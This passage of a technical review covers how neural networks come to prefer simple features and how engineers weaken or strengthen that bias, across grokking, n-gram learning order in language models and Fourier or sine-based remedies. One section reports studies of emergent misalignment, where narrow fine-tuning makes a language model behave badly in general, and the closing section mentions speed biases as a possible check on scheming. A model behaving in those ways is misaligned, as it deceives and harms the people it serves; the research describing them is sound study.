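The experiments so far mostly hold the size of the training set fixed. In the compression account of Marty and colleagues, changing the size can change the preferred feature. The total cost of a solution is

L + N × e,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the solution, N is the number of training examples, and e is the average number of bits needed to encode each label once the solution is known.

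Suppose colour gives the right label 75% of the time, digit shape gives it 85% of the time, and a set of small watermarks combined with colour always gives it. The labels then cost 0.81, 0.61 and 0 bits each. If the descriptions cost 100, 1,000 and 12,000 bits, the totals are:

| Training examples | Colour | Digit shape | Watermarks with colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 911 | 1,610 | 12,000 |
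| 10,000 | 8,213 | 7,098 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 24,438 | 19,295 | 12,000 |

Using shape gives the shortest total description from about 4,500 examples, when its saving of 0.2 bits per label offsets the 900 extra bits needed to describe it. Using the watermarks gives the shortest from about 18,000. If the watermarks are absent or misleading after training, a network trained on 10,000 examples will perform better than one trained on 30,000.

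To estimate L for a real network, Marty and colleagues train new networks on progressively larger data sets in which only one feature is informative, and add up the extra loss on unseen labels before the network has fully learned that feature. If the extra loss is 1 bit for each of the first 100 examples and half a bit for each of the next 400, the estimate is 300 bits. A simple solution is therefore one that the network can learn from few examples. This makes the account more a way to predict which of several features a network will use, based on how quickly networks learn each one separately, than a derivation from first principles.

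The benchmark used digits with colours and watermarks. The meaning of a colour depended on which of two environments an image came from. Each environment had its own set of random watermarks, so to use them a network had to memorise which watermarks belonged to which environment. The researchers trained small fully connected networks with AdamW on different numbers of images, then shuffled one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They defined the switch as the data-set size at which shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other.

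The predicted and observed sizes correlated at 0.976 across tasks that varied in noise and number of watermarks. When the digits were 85% reliable and each environment had 50 watermarks, reliance on digits peaked at an intermediate data-set size and then fell. More watermarks delayed the switch, as the formula predicts. The change was gradual in the networks but abrupt in the theory, which considers only solutions that use separate features. The theory does not yet cover natural images, which contain many overlapping and partly reliable features.

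The formula may also explain why the network didn't use the slabs. In the noisy version, the linear feature left 10% of the labels undetermined, so slabs that predict every label would save only 0.1 bits per example. If describing a slab solution takes 5,000 more bits than describing the linear one, the network should switch to the slabs only above 50,000 examples. A network could therefore leave a feature unused when a simpler one is available, even if it can fully learn that feature on its own.

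### Grokking and the change from one solution to another

The compression experiment compares networks trained separately on different amounts of data. A single network can also change its solution during training. In grokking, a network fits its training examples while still failing on new ones, and then, often after many more steps, begins to generalise. Alethea Power and colleagues described the effect in 2022 in small transformers trained on tables of operations such as modular arithmetic. Grokking differs from the slow learning in the noisy-parity study, where the network has not yet fit even its training examples.

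In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Vikrant Varma and colleagues propose that weight decay drives a network's shift from memorising answers to using a general solution. They suppose that the network learns a memorising circuit quickly and a general one slowly. Both can fit the data, but the general circuit produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Gradient starvation seems to prevent the shift, because a network that has memorised every answer gets little training signal from any of them. In their account, weight decay restores some of that signal by continually shrinking the memorising circuit's outputs, and the network gradually shifts to the general circuit.

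A network needs more weight to memorise more examples, but the general rule needs the same weight however many examples there are. If the general circuit needs 600 units of weight and memorising needs one unit per example, memorising needs less weight than the general circuit below 600 examples and more above. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network that had already grokked should return to memorising if training continued on a data set below the critical size. They observed this and named it "ungrokking". They also observed partial generalisation near the critical size, where the two circuits need about the same weight. These are strong tests because nobody had previously reported the predicted behaviour.

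In 2023, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed instead that the network first fits the data in the kernel regime, where its features barely change, and generalises only later, when the features adapt to the task. They demonstrated the delay in a two-layer network trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so that penalty can't be the cause in every case. Their explanation is consistent with the delay that Jiang and colleagues produced by enlarging the initial weights, since large initial weights favour the kernel regime.

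Numerical precision can also matter. Lucas Prieto and colleagues reported in 2025 that, without regularisation, outputs can grow so large that rounding errors in the softmax function (which turns outputs into probabilities) stop learning before the network generalises. Correcting these errors allowed grokking without weight decay. The circuit account's predictions about data-set size were still successful, but weight decay now looks like one of several ways to keep a network learning after it has memorised its data.

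### Broad and narrow solutions in fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning, which continues a trained model's training on a smaller data set, can create a similar ambiguity. If every example contains a bad answer on one subject, a language model could learn to answer badly on that subject or to behave badly in general. Both solutions fit the examples, but asking the model questions on other subjects can show which one it learned. If the bad behaviour spreads beyond the original subject, it is called emergent misalignment.

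In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a narrower solution. They found no strong run that behaved better on the broad questions at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't easily reach a narrow solution, though one may exist in a part of parameter space that these schedules never explored. Misalignment also spread unevenly across questions. The model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards, much as the features readable in an untrained image network predict which ones it will prefer after training.

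Unnoticed features of the training data can make this kind of test misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow fine-tuning again produced broad misalignment, and a few well-behaved examples then seemed to remove it almost at once. The researchers traced most of this rapid recovery to differences in response length. After they equalised the lengths while preserving the meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Length was another predictive feature, and a test that varies only the subject of the questions can't detect it.

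## Tracing the order of learning in language models

A language model's average loss usually falls smoothly during training, which hides the order in which the model learns particular patterns. Researchers can study this order using checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. For example, they can give the same sentence to checkpoints from steps 100, 1,000 and 100,000 and compare the predictions. To interpret the differences, they need simpler predictors whose behaviour they fully understand, such as n-gram models.

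### Comparing checkpoints with n-gram models

An n-gram model predicts a word by counting what followed the previous n − 1 words in its training text. Take the last word of "the cat sat on the mat". In an imaginary corpus of a million words, the counts might be:

| Model | Context it uses | Times the context occurs | Times "mat" follows | Probability of "mat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | none | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 |
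| Bigram | the | 60,000 | 60 | 0.001 |
| Trigram | on the | 3,000 | 30 | 0.01 |
| 4-gram | sat on the | 40 | 20 | 0.5 |

A 5-gram model would predict the next word from "cat sat on the". If the corpus never contains "cat sat on the mat", a common remedy is to multiply the 4-gram probability by 0.4, which gives 0.2 here.

A checkpoint that gives "mat" a probability of about 0.0001 in every context behaves like the unigram model. If it gives "mat" a probability of 0.001 whenever the previous word is "the", regardless of the earlier words, it behaves like the bigram model. Researchers make this comparison across thousands of words by correlating the logarithms of the checkpoint's probabilities with those of each n-gram model. They should fit the n-gram models to the same text that the language model trained on.

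### The same sequence across architectures

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared 1,418 language model checkpoints with n-gram models. Most came from Pythia, a family of transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints. The rest came from GPT-2 models of two sizes and 18 small models trained for the study. Six of these 18 were transformers, six used Mamba (a state-space architecture) and six used RWKV (a modern recurrent network). The test set had about 78,000 words, each in a sentence that did not appear in the training data.

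The correlation with unigram predictions peaked first, followed by the correlations with bigrams, trigrams and longer n-grams, up to the limit of five words. As the models' predictions moved towards those of longer n-grams, they moved away from those of shorter ones, and larger models' predictions moved further. Architecture made little difference. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 small models correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher.

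N-gram models of different lengths often give similar predictions, so Michaelov and colleagues also used a regression to separate their contributions. It predicted the language model's log-probability for each word from the word's unigram log-probability, its 5-gram log-probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. Early in training, the unigram weight rose sharply while the 5-gram weight dipped slightly below zero. The unigram weight then fell and the 5-gram weight rose until both began to level off.

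When the unigram weight was at its peak, the three predictors together explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in log-probability, depending on the model. The fit then declined, but after the earliest steps the predictors always explained at least half of the variation. The 98% fit therefore comes from an early stage, when a model does little more than track how common words are. The largest Pythia models had the worst fit late in training, when they also scored highest on standard benchmarks, so they had probably learned patterns that none of the three predictors captures.

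The unigram weight never returned to zero, so the models kept part of what they learned first. Even late in training, they gave common words more probability than the 5-gram predictions justified.

These results may not extend to many rare words, because the test set contained only words that every model represents as a single token. It also excluded capitalised words, and therefore most names. The Mamba and RWKV models were small and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

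### Statistics of increasing complexity

Michaelov and colleagues cite work from 2016 that had already found a similar order of n-gram learning in recurrent networks. Research on image classification later led to a more general idea, the distributional simplicity bias. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) proposed it for classifiers in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*.

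In one experiment, researchers trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and copies of it, with the same initial weights, on artificial versions of the data set. The crudest version preserved only the average and the pairwise correlations of the pixels in each class, so its images looked nothing like photographs. For about 50 steps, the network trained on these images was as accurate on real photographs as the one trained on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on more realistic images from two generative models matched its accuracy for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

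Refinetti and colleagues also analysed a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. It first used the difference between the class averages, then corrected for the spread of inputs within each class, and finally used fourth-order statistics. Its decision boundary stayed flat throughout, so the function it computed did not become more complex as it used more complex statistics.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training networks on real data and testing them on artificial data. They also extended the idea to text by proving that n-gram rates are moments, the averages of products that statisticians use to describe a distribution. If each word is represented as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that word's place, the average of the entry for "mat" is the word's occurrence rate. The average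 product of the entry for "the" at one position and the entry for "mat" at the next is the rate of "the mat". Learning unigrams before bigrams in text therefore corresponds to learning averages before correlations.

To test this, Belrose and colleagues generated nonsense text from unigram and bigram models and measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on it. A model that uses only word frequencies should predict unigram text as well as any model can. Loss reached its first low point on unigram text before it did on bigram text, with both lows between about steps 64 and 256. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000, presumably because the models had begun to predict structure that the nonsense text lacked.

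In larger models, losses on n-gram text later fell again. By then the models could infer the text's statistics from the beginning of the same passage, an ability called in-context learning. In the 12-billion-parameter model, predictions of bigram text improved over the course of a passage only after training step 8,000. Good predictions of n-gram text late in training are therefore not evidence that a model has returned to relying on the simple statistics it learned early.

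### A learning time for each token

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) tracked the loss on each of a million tokens across five training runs. The loss on individual tokens rose and fell suddenly, at surprisingly consistent points across runs. The models learned common tokens earlier than rare ones and were less likely to forget them.

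Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, turn such curves into a learning time for each token. They fit the token's loss at step t with an S-shaped curve,

loss(t) ≈ B + D × [1 − 1/(1 + e^(−s(t − τ)))],

where B is the loss after the drop, D is the size of the drop and s is its steepness. The learning time τ is the midpoint of the drop. If a token's loss falls from 6 to 1 and passes 3.5 at step 20,000, its learning time is 20,000. A token here means one occurrence in one context, so the same word can have different learning times in different sentences.

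The main run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of English, Chinese, mathematics and code. On average, the model learned more frequent tokens earlier and tokens that needed more context later. The researchers defined the context a token needs as the shortest context that recovers 90% of the predictive performance possible with the full context. Learning time kept increasing for tokens that needed more than 256 preceding tokens. The model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then those from mathematics, then code.

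A weakness of the fitting method is that it assigns a single main learning time even to a token whose loss drifts down slowly or drops twice. Wang, Yang and colleagues show that the average of all the fitted curves closely matches the real loss, but errors in individual curves could cancel out in that average. Better evidence for the method comes from their plots of raw curves, many of which show one main drop, and from repeated runs, in which example tokens drop at similar times.

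### How separate steps add up to a smooth curve

Suppose a validation set has 1,600 tokens, and the loss on each token falls abruptly from 5 to 1 when the model learns it. Suppose also that the share of unlearned tokens halves each time the number of training steps quadruples.

| Training step | Tokens learned | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 5 |
| 4,000 | 800 | 3 |
| 16,000 | 1,200 | 2 |
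| 64,000 | 1,400 | 1.5 |
| 256,000 | 1,500 | 1.25 |

Each token lowers the average by only 0.0025 when the model learns it, so a plot would show a smooth curve. The part of the loss above 1 halves each time the training length quadruples. This is a power law, the shape that language-model losses typically follow, even though no single token's loss has that shape. The modes of a linear network can combine in the same way when the network moves from saddle to saddle.

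Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing every token's drop in loss with one average shape, keeping only each token's learning time. The result closely matched the rate at which the real loss fell, so the distribution of learning times accounts for most of the shape of the total loss. They also trained a model on arithmetic problems with ten equally common levels of difficulty. Its loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law.

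### Broad categories before their members

A model can also learn which kind of word comes next before it learns which words of that kind are possible. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language with four classes of 40 words each, M, N, P and Q, which always appear in that order. Each string has a filler word at its beginning or end, which varies the positions of the other words. N, P and Q each have two halves, and the N, P and Q words in a string come from matching halves. P and Q also divide into quarters of ten words, and only Q words from the matching quarter can follow a P word.

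In one model, the internal word vectors had separated into the broad classes P and Q by step 24,000, into halves by step 69,000 and into quarters by step 134,000. The predictions of 100 models with different random starting weights developed in the same order. At step 15,000, given a string that ended with a word from the first quarter of P, one model ranked all 40 Q words above every other word. But among the Q words, it ranked some that had never followed a word from that quarter above some that had.

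The network's predictions at step 15,000 resemble those of a bigram model that uses only the class of each word. A bigram model of individual words would not make that mistake, because it gives zero probability to any pair that never occurs. A unigram model would make a different mistake, spreading its probability over M, N and P words as well.

This conflicts with the n-gram account only if that account means a network learns the exact table of word pairs before anything longer. The n-gram sequence describes how much context a model uses, while the artificial language shows how finely it distinguishes words within that context. A model could come to use longer contexts during training and still learn broad distinctions before fine ones at each length. The correlations in real text can't rule this out, because predictions based on word classes also correlate with those based on exact pairs.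 One test would be to add a class-based bigram model, which uses only the previous word's part of speech, and see whether its correlation peaks before the ordinary bigram model's.

Adjacent pairs alone don't explain why the broad classes come first. In a table of how often each P word precedes each Q word, the four matching quarters form equal blocks, so the broad and fine distinctions have equal singular values. The rest of the string may explain the order, because the M, N and P words all indicate that a Q word is coming, but only N and P indicate which half it belongs to, and only P indicates which quarter. No one has tested this explanation.

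The networks were also tiny, with one layer, one attention head and only four numbers to represent each word. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott say they are certain that large models can't learn to assemble fragments into words before they learn grammar. The experiment doesn't justify that confidence. All the words within a class were equally common, but in real text some pairs of fragments occur very often, and a model might learn those pairs early.

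### Occurrence rate against complexity in text

Models may learn short patterns first because they are simple or because they are common. The two explanations are hard to separate because a phrase can't occur more often than a shorter phrase it contains. For example, "on the mat" can't occur more often than "the mat". Patterns in broad categories are also more common than patterns in narrow ones. Every string in the artificial language shows that Q follows P, but only a quarter of the strings show what follows any one quarter of P.

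In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded when models reached fixed accuracy thresholds on a set of tasks. The order was similar across 45 pairs of models, with an average correlation of 0.81. Models mostly learned tasks that combined several skills after the tasks for the individual skills. That could be because a combined task depends on its parts, but text that uses all those skills together may also be rarer.

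The arithmetic experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues comes closer to separating the explanations. The problems used addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 23, and difficulty was the length of the expression, from 1 to 10. Although every length was equally common, the model learned the short expressions first and the long ones last. When the researchers skewed the data toward short expressions, with length 1 about 100 times as common as length 10, the model learned individual examples in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two runs.

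However, even when all lengths are equally common, individual short expressions appear more often than long ones because there are fewer of them. If length 1 means a single operation, there are only 3 × 23 × 23 = 1,587 such expressions. With about 5 million training examples of each length, each of these would appear roughly 3,200 times, while a typical ten-operation expression would appear once at most, so the model could have memorised the short ones. A mixture with more long expressions than short ones would be a more informative test, but neither mixture was weighted that way.

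Occurrence rate has an effect of its own. When Wang, Yang and colleagues increased the share of examples that the model was about to learn, without changing their difficulty, learning happened earlier and the individual drops were no larger. The size of this effect probably depends on the optimiser, since Adam is less sensitive than gradient descent to how rare a word is.

Researchers could first compare tokens in natural text that occur equally often but need different amounts of context to predict. They would have more control if they planted artificial patterns in the training text, including a long-range rule that occurs often and a two-word rule that occurs rarely. If the model learned the long-range rule first, frequency would have mattered more than length. Varying how often each rule occurs over several runs would show how much extra exposure offsets a given increase in length.

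### Matching n-gram predictions without an n-gram mechanism

A model can make the same predictions as a bigram model without storing word pairs. After "the", for example, it might predict nouns in proportion to how common they are, which would correlate well with the bigram counts. Michaelov and colleagues faced a related problem because one version of their measure of similarity in meaning correlated with unigram log-probability at almost 0.7. Its early peak could therefore have been an effect of word frequency alone. In the regression, which controls for word frequency, similarity still made a separate contribution from early in training.

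Changing the input gives stronger evidence than correlation. If a checkpoint behaves like a bigram model, replacing everything except the previous word should leave its prediction unchanged. Belrose and colleagues used a version of this test, with nonsense text that preserves short patterns but removes longer ones. A model that passes could still compute its predictions in many ways.

Identifying the mechanism requires looking inside the network. Michaelov and colleagues cite work that found individual neurons that respond to particular n-grams, and small bigram circuits in Pythia that persist throughout training. Disabling such a circuit at successive checkpoints would show when the model depends on it. If the model's predictions still resembled those of a bigram model without the circuit, some other part of the network would have to be responsible.

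### Changes that happen between checkpoints

Pythia's early checkpoints are at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and the next is at step 1,000. Each step covers about 2 million tokens, so the model trains on nearly a billion tokens between steps 512 and 1,000. If it learned two patterns in that interval, the checkpoints could not show which it learned first.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, compare the timing of events at 19 Pythia checkpoints. To allow for the gaps between checkpoints, they treat two events as simultaneous if the later one occurs at less than about 1.4 times the step number of the earlier one. This factor is half the typical spacing between checkpoints on a logarithmic scale.

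Their results also suggest that changes in predictions can lag behind changes inside the network. For each of 12 concepts, such as part of speech, they trained a linear classifier to read the concept from the model's internal activations. They measured how much of the gradient of the loss lay along the directions the classifier used, compared with those used by a control classifier trained on random labels. The first clear peak in this measure came before the classifier's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 concepts in a 410-million-parameter model and for 9 in a 1-billion-parameter model. The peak also came before the corresponding shift in how closely the model's predictions matched n-gram predictions. But a classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses the concept, so this is evidence only about when the information becomes available.

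The learning-rate schedule can also affect the timing, because most training runs begin with a warm-up period of small updates. Belrose and colleagues trained two small Pythia models with a warm-up of 14,300 steps, a tenth of the full run, and found no consistent change in the overall shape of the n-gram loss curves. Researchers can time learning more precisely by saving checkpoints more often during the first few thousand steps, which takes few resources for small models. Michaelov and colleagues have released 73 checkpoints for each of their 18 models but analyzed only ten per model, so others could examine the early phases more closely without training new models.

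## Strengthening or weakening a bias on purpose

Frequency bias helps when the fast variation in the data is noise, but hinders learning when that variation is part of the target. Engineers can weaken the bias by changing the inputs, the activation functions, the loss or the optimiser, and can strengthen it with most of the same methods. Proposals to add a speed bias aim to reduce the compute needed to run models and, more speculatively, to discourage scheming.

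### How to tell that a bias is getting in the way

A network can learn a photograph by taking a pixel's coordinates as input and returning its colour. An example in *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) shows that the picture comes out blurry when the network is given raw coordinates. Edges and textures are missing because they are high frequencies of the function from position to colour, and the network learns high frequencies last.

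Splitting the residual by frequency helps to rule out other causes. If the low-frequency error has almost vanished and the high-frequency error is still falling slowly, frequency bias is the likely cause. If the high-frequency error has stopped falling, the network may be unable to represent those frequencies. In Dolean (2026), *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*, a model with 64 ReLU features reached only 58% of the correct amplitude at frequency 10, even at convergence. If the error falls on the training points but not on held-out ones, the high-frequency part may be noise, in which case weakening the bias would make the held-out error worse.

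Good training accuracy with poor test accuracy is harder to interpret, because it has many causes. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, offer a useful check. They step along a straight line between two training inputs and add up the changes in the output,

TV = |f(x₂) − f(x₁)| + |f(x₃) − f(x₂)| + …,

then average this total variation over many pairs. An output that climbs once from 0 to 1 scores 1, and one that goes up and back down five times scores 10. If test accuracy rises with TV across models trained with different settings, the usual preference for simple functions is probably too strong for the task. One caution is that TV computed on raw class scores also rises when the scores merely get larger, which is the problem Chang and colleagues found in a similar measure.

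### Fourier input features

A Fourier feature is a sine or cosine of the input, calculated before the first layer. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues showed that these features let an ordinary fully connected network learn fine detail it otherwise misses (*Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, 2020).

If a network receives sin(2πx) and cos(2πx) as inputs, with x between 0 and 1, the target sin(2π·10x) is a wave of frequency 10 on a circle. If it receives sin(2π·10x) and cos(2π·10x) instead, the input point goes round the circle ten times as x runs from 0 to 1, and the target rises and falls once per lap. The target is then a wave of frequency 1 in the new coordinates, so under the 1/k² law the network learns it about 100 times sooner.

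The drawback of using only the fast pair of features is that its values repeat. The inputs x = 0.03 and x = 0.13 give the same features, so the network has to give them the same output. It therefore can't learn sin(2πx), which is 0.19 at the first point and 0.73 at the second. Adding the slow pair removes this restriction, and in practice people supply many frequencies at once.

With frequencies b₁, …, bₘ, the dot product between the features of x and those of x′ is

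Σⱼ cos(2πbⱼ(x − x′)).

This similarity depends only on the distance between the two inputs, so Tancik and colleagues call the resulting kernel stationary. The chosen frequencies set its bandwidth, or how quickly similarity fades with distance. For two inputs 0.05 apart, the slow pair alone gives a similarity of 0.95 out of a possible 1. Adding the fast pair gives −0.05 out of a possible 2. A training step on one input then hardly changes the output at the other, so the network can quickly learn different answers for them. The bias toward similar answers for nearby inputs is also weaker where there are no data.

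A common method draws the frequencies from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation σ that can be tuned. If σ is too small, the result stays blurry, and if it is too large, the network fits the training points but ripples between them. For physics problems, there may be a better way to choose the distribution than trial and error. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) learns the solution of a differential equation by minimising how much its output violates the equation. *Operator-informed initialization for Fourier features physics-informed neural networks* (2026) recommends matching the initial distribution to the range of frequencies that the equation emphasises.

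Changes that help a network learn high-frequency signal faster also make it fit high-frequency noise faster. Under the 1/k² law, a plain network that has removed 95% of its error at frequency 1 has fitted only about 3% of any noise at frequency 10. A network that learns both frequencies at the same rate has fitted 95% of that noise by then, so early stopping no longer filters it out. Jiang and colleagues also credit frequency bias with improving generalisation by suppressing high-frequency noise.

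### Sine activations

Fourier features fix the frequencies before training. Sitzmann, Martel and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions*, put them inside the network instead, where training can adjust them. Their design, SIREN, uses a sine as the activation in each layer, so that

h_next = sin(Wh + b).

The first layer amounts to a set of Fourier features with trainable frequencies and phases. Later layers take sines of sums of sines, which produces multiples and combinations of those frequencies.

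The initial weights need care. *Implicit Neural Representations*, a 2026 overview of networks that store signals, describes SIREN as a coordinated design and not just a change of activation. According to *Implicit Neural Representations* (2026), each weight starts at a random value between −√(6/n) and √(6/n), where n is the number of inputs to the layer. To see why, suppose the sums entering one layer are roughly normal with variance v. Ignoring the bias terms, the sums entering the next layer have variance

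1 − e^(−2v),

which settles at about 0.8 after a few layers. The signal neither fades nor grows. With weights twice as large, the variance settles near 4, where the sums often swing past the peaks of the sine and every layer adds faster oscillations. This fits the finding in *Neural Redshift* that the complexity of random sine networks rises steeply with depth and weight scale.

SIREN also represents each weight as W = ω₀W̃ and trains W̃. The initial function stays the same, but each step of plain gradient descent moves W by ω₀² times as much. With the common choice of ω₀ = 30, that is a factor of 900, or 30 with Adam, whose steps don't scale with the gradient. A value of ω₀ that works for one signal and optimiser can therefore be unstable with another.

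Sitzmann and colleagues fitted networks with different activation functions to a natural image. Only SIREN, which uses sine activations, and a ReLU network with a form of Fourier features reproduced the image accurately, and only SIREN also reproduced its derivatives. The derivative of a sine is a cosine, which is a shifted sine, so the derivative of a SIREN is also a SIREN. A ReLU network has a second derivative of zero almost everywhere. SIREN is therefore useful when the training data are derivatives. For example, it can reconstruct an image from only the changes in brightness between neighbouring points.

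### Losses that weight derivatives

Another remedy is to change the loss instead of the network. If the residual is a wave a·sin(2πkx), its slope has amplitude 2πka. A loss that penalizes the squared slope of the residual therefore gives frequency k a weight proportional to k², so an error at frequency 10 counts 100 times as much as an error of the same amplitude at frequency 1. In the kernel regime, this weight multiplies the rate at which each mode is learned. Where the kernel's eigenvalues fall as 1/k², the weight cancels the decay and every frequency is learned at the same rate.

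Such a loss usually also needs a term for the values, because slopes don't determine a constant offset. It also multiplies measurement noise by k², which is a serious drawback for instrument data but not for equations, where the derivatives are exact. Losses built from high-order equations can overcorrect. Dolean cites a rule that, for a PINN loss built from an equation of order p, the condition number grows as the ratio of the highest to the lowest frequency raised to the power 2p. For a second-order equation and frequencies from 1 to 10, that is a factor of 10,000.

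### Locally gated ReLU features

Dolean starts from the kind of model that Macià and Nakamura analysed, a sum of ReLU features with fixed switching points. Two features with nearby switching points are almost the same function, so learning to tell them apart takes a long time. With N features, the ratio of the fastest to the slowest rate of learning grows as N⁴.

The gated design multiplies each feature by a "hat", a triangular weight that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 over a short window. The hats add up to 1 everywhere, and each overlaps only its two neighbours. With one ReLU per window, and after rescaling, a feature's inner product is 11/15 with itself and 2/15 with each neighbour. A pattern whose phase advances by an angle ζ from one window to the next then has the learning rate

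11/15 + (4/15) cos ζ.

This value always lies between 7/15 and 1. Away from the ends of the interval, the network therefore learns the fastest frequency at most about 2.1 times as fast as the slowest, however many windows there are. The guarantee weakens when each window holds more ReLUs. With two per window, the limit rises to about 190 times.

To test this, Dolean trained models with 64 features to reproduce ten sine waves of equal amplitude, with frequencies from 1 to 10. She measured how long each wave took to reach 90% of its final amplitude. The gated model had two ReLUs per window. She repeated the test with Poisson's equation, −u″ = f, using a loss that in effect compares slopes. The table gives the longest time divided by the shortest.

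| Model | Loss on values | Loss on slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU features | 190,000 | 2.2 |
| Gated ReLU features | 4.5 | 11.0 |

Either remedy alone removes most of the disparity. Together they overcorrect and make frequency 1 the slowest to be learned, because the loss on slopes favours high frequencies and the gated model no longer has an opposite bias to offset it. A preconditioner, which rescales the gradient using the known overlaps between features, reduced the disparity from 11.0 to 4.4. It made almost no difference with another target whose amplitudes rose with frequency.

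The gated model kept its advantage on values for all five targets Dolean tried, with ratios between 2.8 and 6.6. The advantage remained when training also adjusted the hidden units. In that setting, the gated network learned all ten waves within 4,250 iterations, while the plain network learned only the slowest. Part of the gap must come from what the models can represent, since the plain model never reached the right amplitude at frequency 10. All the results are for a single input variable, and the number of windows needed to cover a space grows quickly with its dimension.

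### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

An ordinary unit adds up weighted inputs and applies a fixed activation to the sum. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) puts a separate trainable function on each connection and adds up the results, so a unit computes φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … . The original version builds each φ from B-splines, smooth bumps that are nonzero only over a few cells of a grid. As with Dolean's hats, adjusting φ in one place doesn't change its value at distant inputs. A finer grid lets φ vary faster.

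*A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that these networks (KANs) weaken frequency bias. One analysis found that shallow KANs learn oscillating patterns within a few iterations, and another found that the eigenvalues of their neural tangent kernel (NTK) fall more slowly than those of ordinary networks. The same two studies found that the wider range of learnable frequencies came with a more sharply curved loss, which can destabilise training, and that very fine grids made the network more sensitive to noise. Making the grid somewhat coarser sometimes improved generalisation.

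Most of the studies in the review found KANs more accurate, but several found no difference and one regression study found them less accurate. KANs tend to take longer per training step, ten times longer in one case. The review tabulates comparisons with plain networks only, so it doesn't show whether a KAN beats an ordinary network with Fourier features, which are much simpler to add.

### Learning the bias from the data

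All these remedies require knowing in advance which way to shift the bias. Teney and colleagues instead use data to find a suitable bias by learning the activation function. Their function is a chain of about 50 straight segments whose heights can take any values. An inner loop trains a network with the activation fixed. An outer loop then adjusts the activation to lower the loss on held-out examples, and the process starts again with new random weights and a new split of the data. Restarting prevents the activation from suiting only one set of initial weights.

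On four standard image classification data sets, small fully connected networks with learned activations performed about as well as those with ReLU. The search ended close to GELU, a widely used smoothed version of ReLU, when it started from ReLU. Starting from zero produced wavelet-like functions that looked quite different but worked equally well.

The results were different when the same images were used for regression. The network had to output the class number itself, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, and the researchers rounded its output to the nearest class. In this task, learned activations clearly improved accuracy, and the more accurate models computed more complex functions. However, on one data set, street photographs of house numbers, models with the same measured complexity differed in accuracy, so the learned activations must also have changed something other than complexity.

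The tabular tests covered 16 real data sets. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Decision trees handle this well because they split on one column at a time, and they usually beat ReLU networks. Learned activations closed the gap, and the best version applied a separate learned function to each column before the first layer, which gave the network sharp boundaries like a tree's. The best level of complexity varied between tables, and ReLU was already close to it on some.

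To test shortcut features, the researchers used collages similar to those of Shah and colleagues, in which a handwritten digit and a small photograph both revealed the class. ReLU networks again used only the digit, and scored no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph revealed the class. An activation function optimised for the photographs made the networks rely more on them, but with enough further training the networks came to rely mainly on the digits again. Finding that activation function also required validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so someone had to know in advance which feature the networks should use.

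The largest gains were on 22 algorithmic tasks of the kind that produce grokking. For addition modulo 27, a learned activation made networks converge about ten times as fast and almost eliminated the usual delay before they generalised. The learned activations looked like sine waves, with a different frequency for each modulus. The researchers also scored each activation on all 22 tasks, as a percentage of the best speed or accuracy achieved on each task.

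| Activation | Average score over 22 tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 19.9 |
| Learned on one task, average of 22 activations | 54.0 |
| Learned on one task, worst and best | 22.2 and 80.5 |
| Learned on all tasks together | 61.5 |

Even the worst learned activation scored above ReLU. The best one was optimised for a single task, yet it outscored the one optimised for all tasks, which suggests that the joint search was far from optimal. Some networks with learned activations also lost test accuracy when training continued, whereas ReLU networks that had grokked did not.

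These experiments used small fully connected networks, and the learned activations benefited from extra tuning on each task. The experiments are good evidence that the usual bias is wrong for some kinds of data, but weaker evidence that a learned activation would improve a modern system, which may already compensate for this bias in other ways.

### Adding a speed bias

In *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*, Colognese describes an idealised procedure for adding a speed bias. It allows only programs that use very little computation on average, searches for one that performs well, and slowly raises the limit until the search succeeds. Following it literally would mean training ever larger networks from scratch, which would take far too much computation, so the practical proposals let one network vary how much computation it uses.

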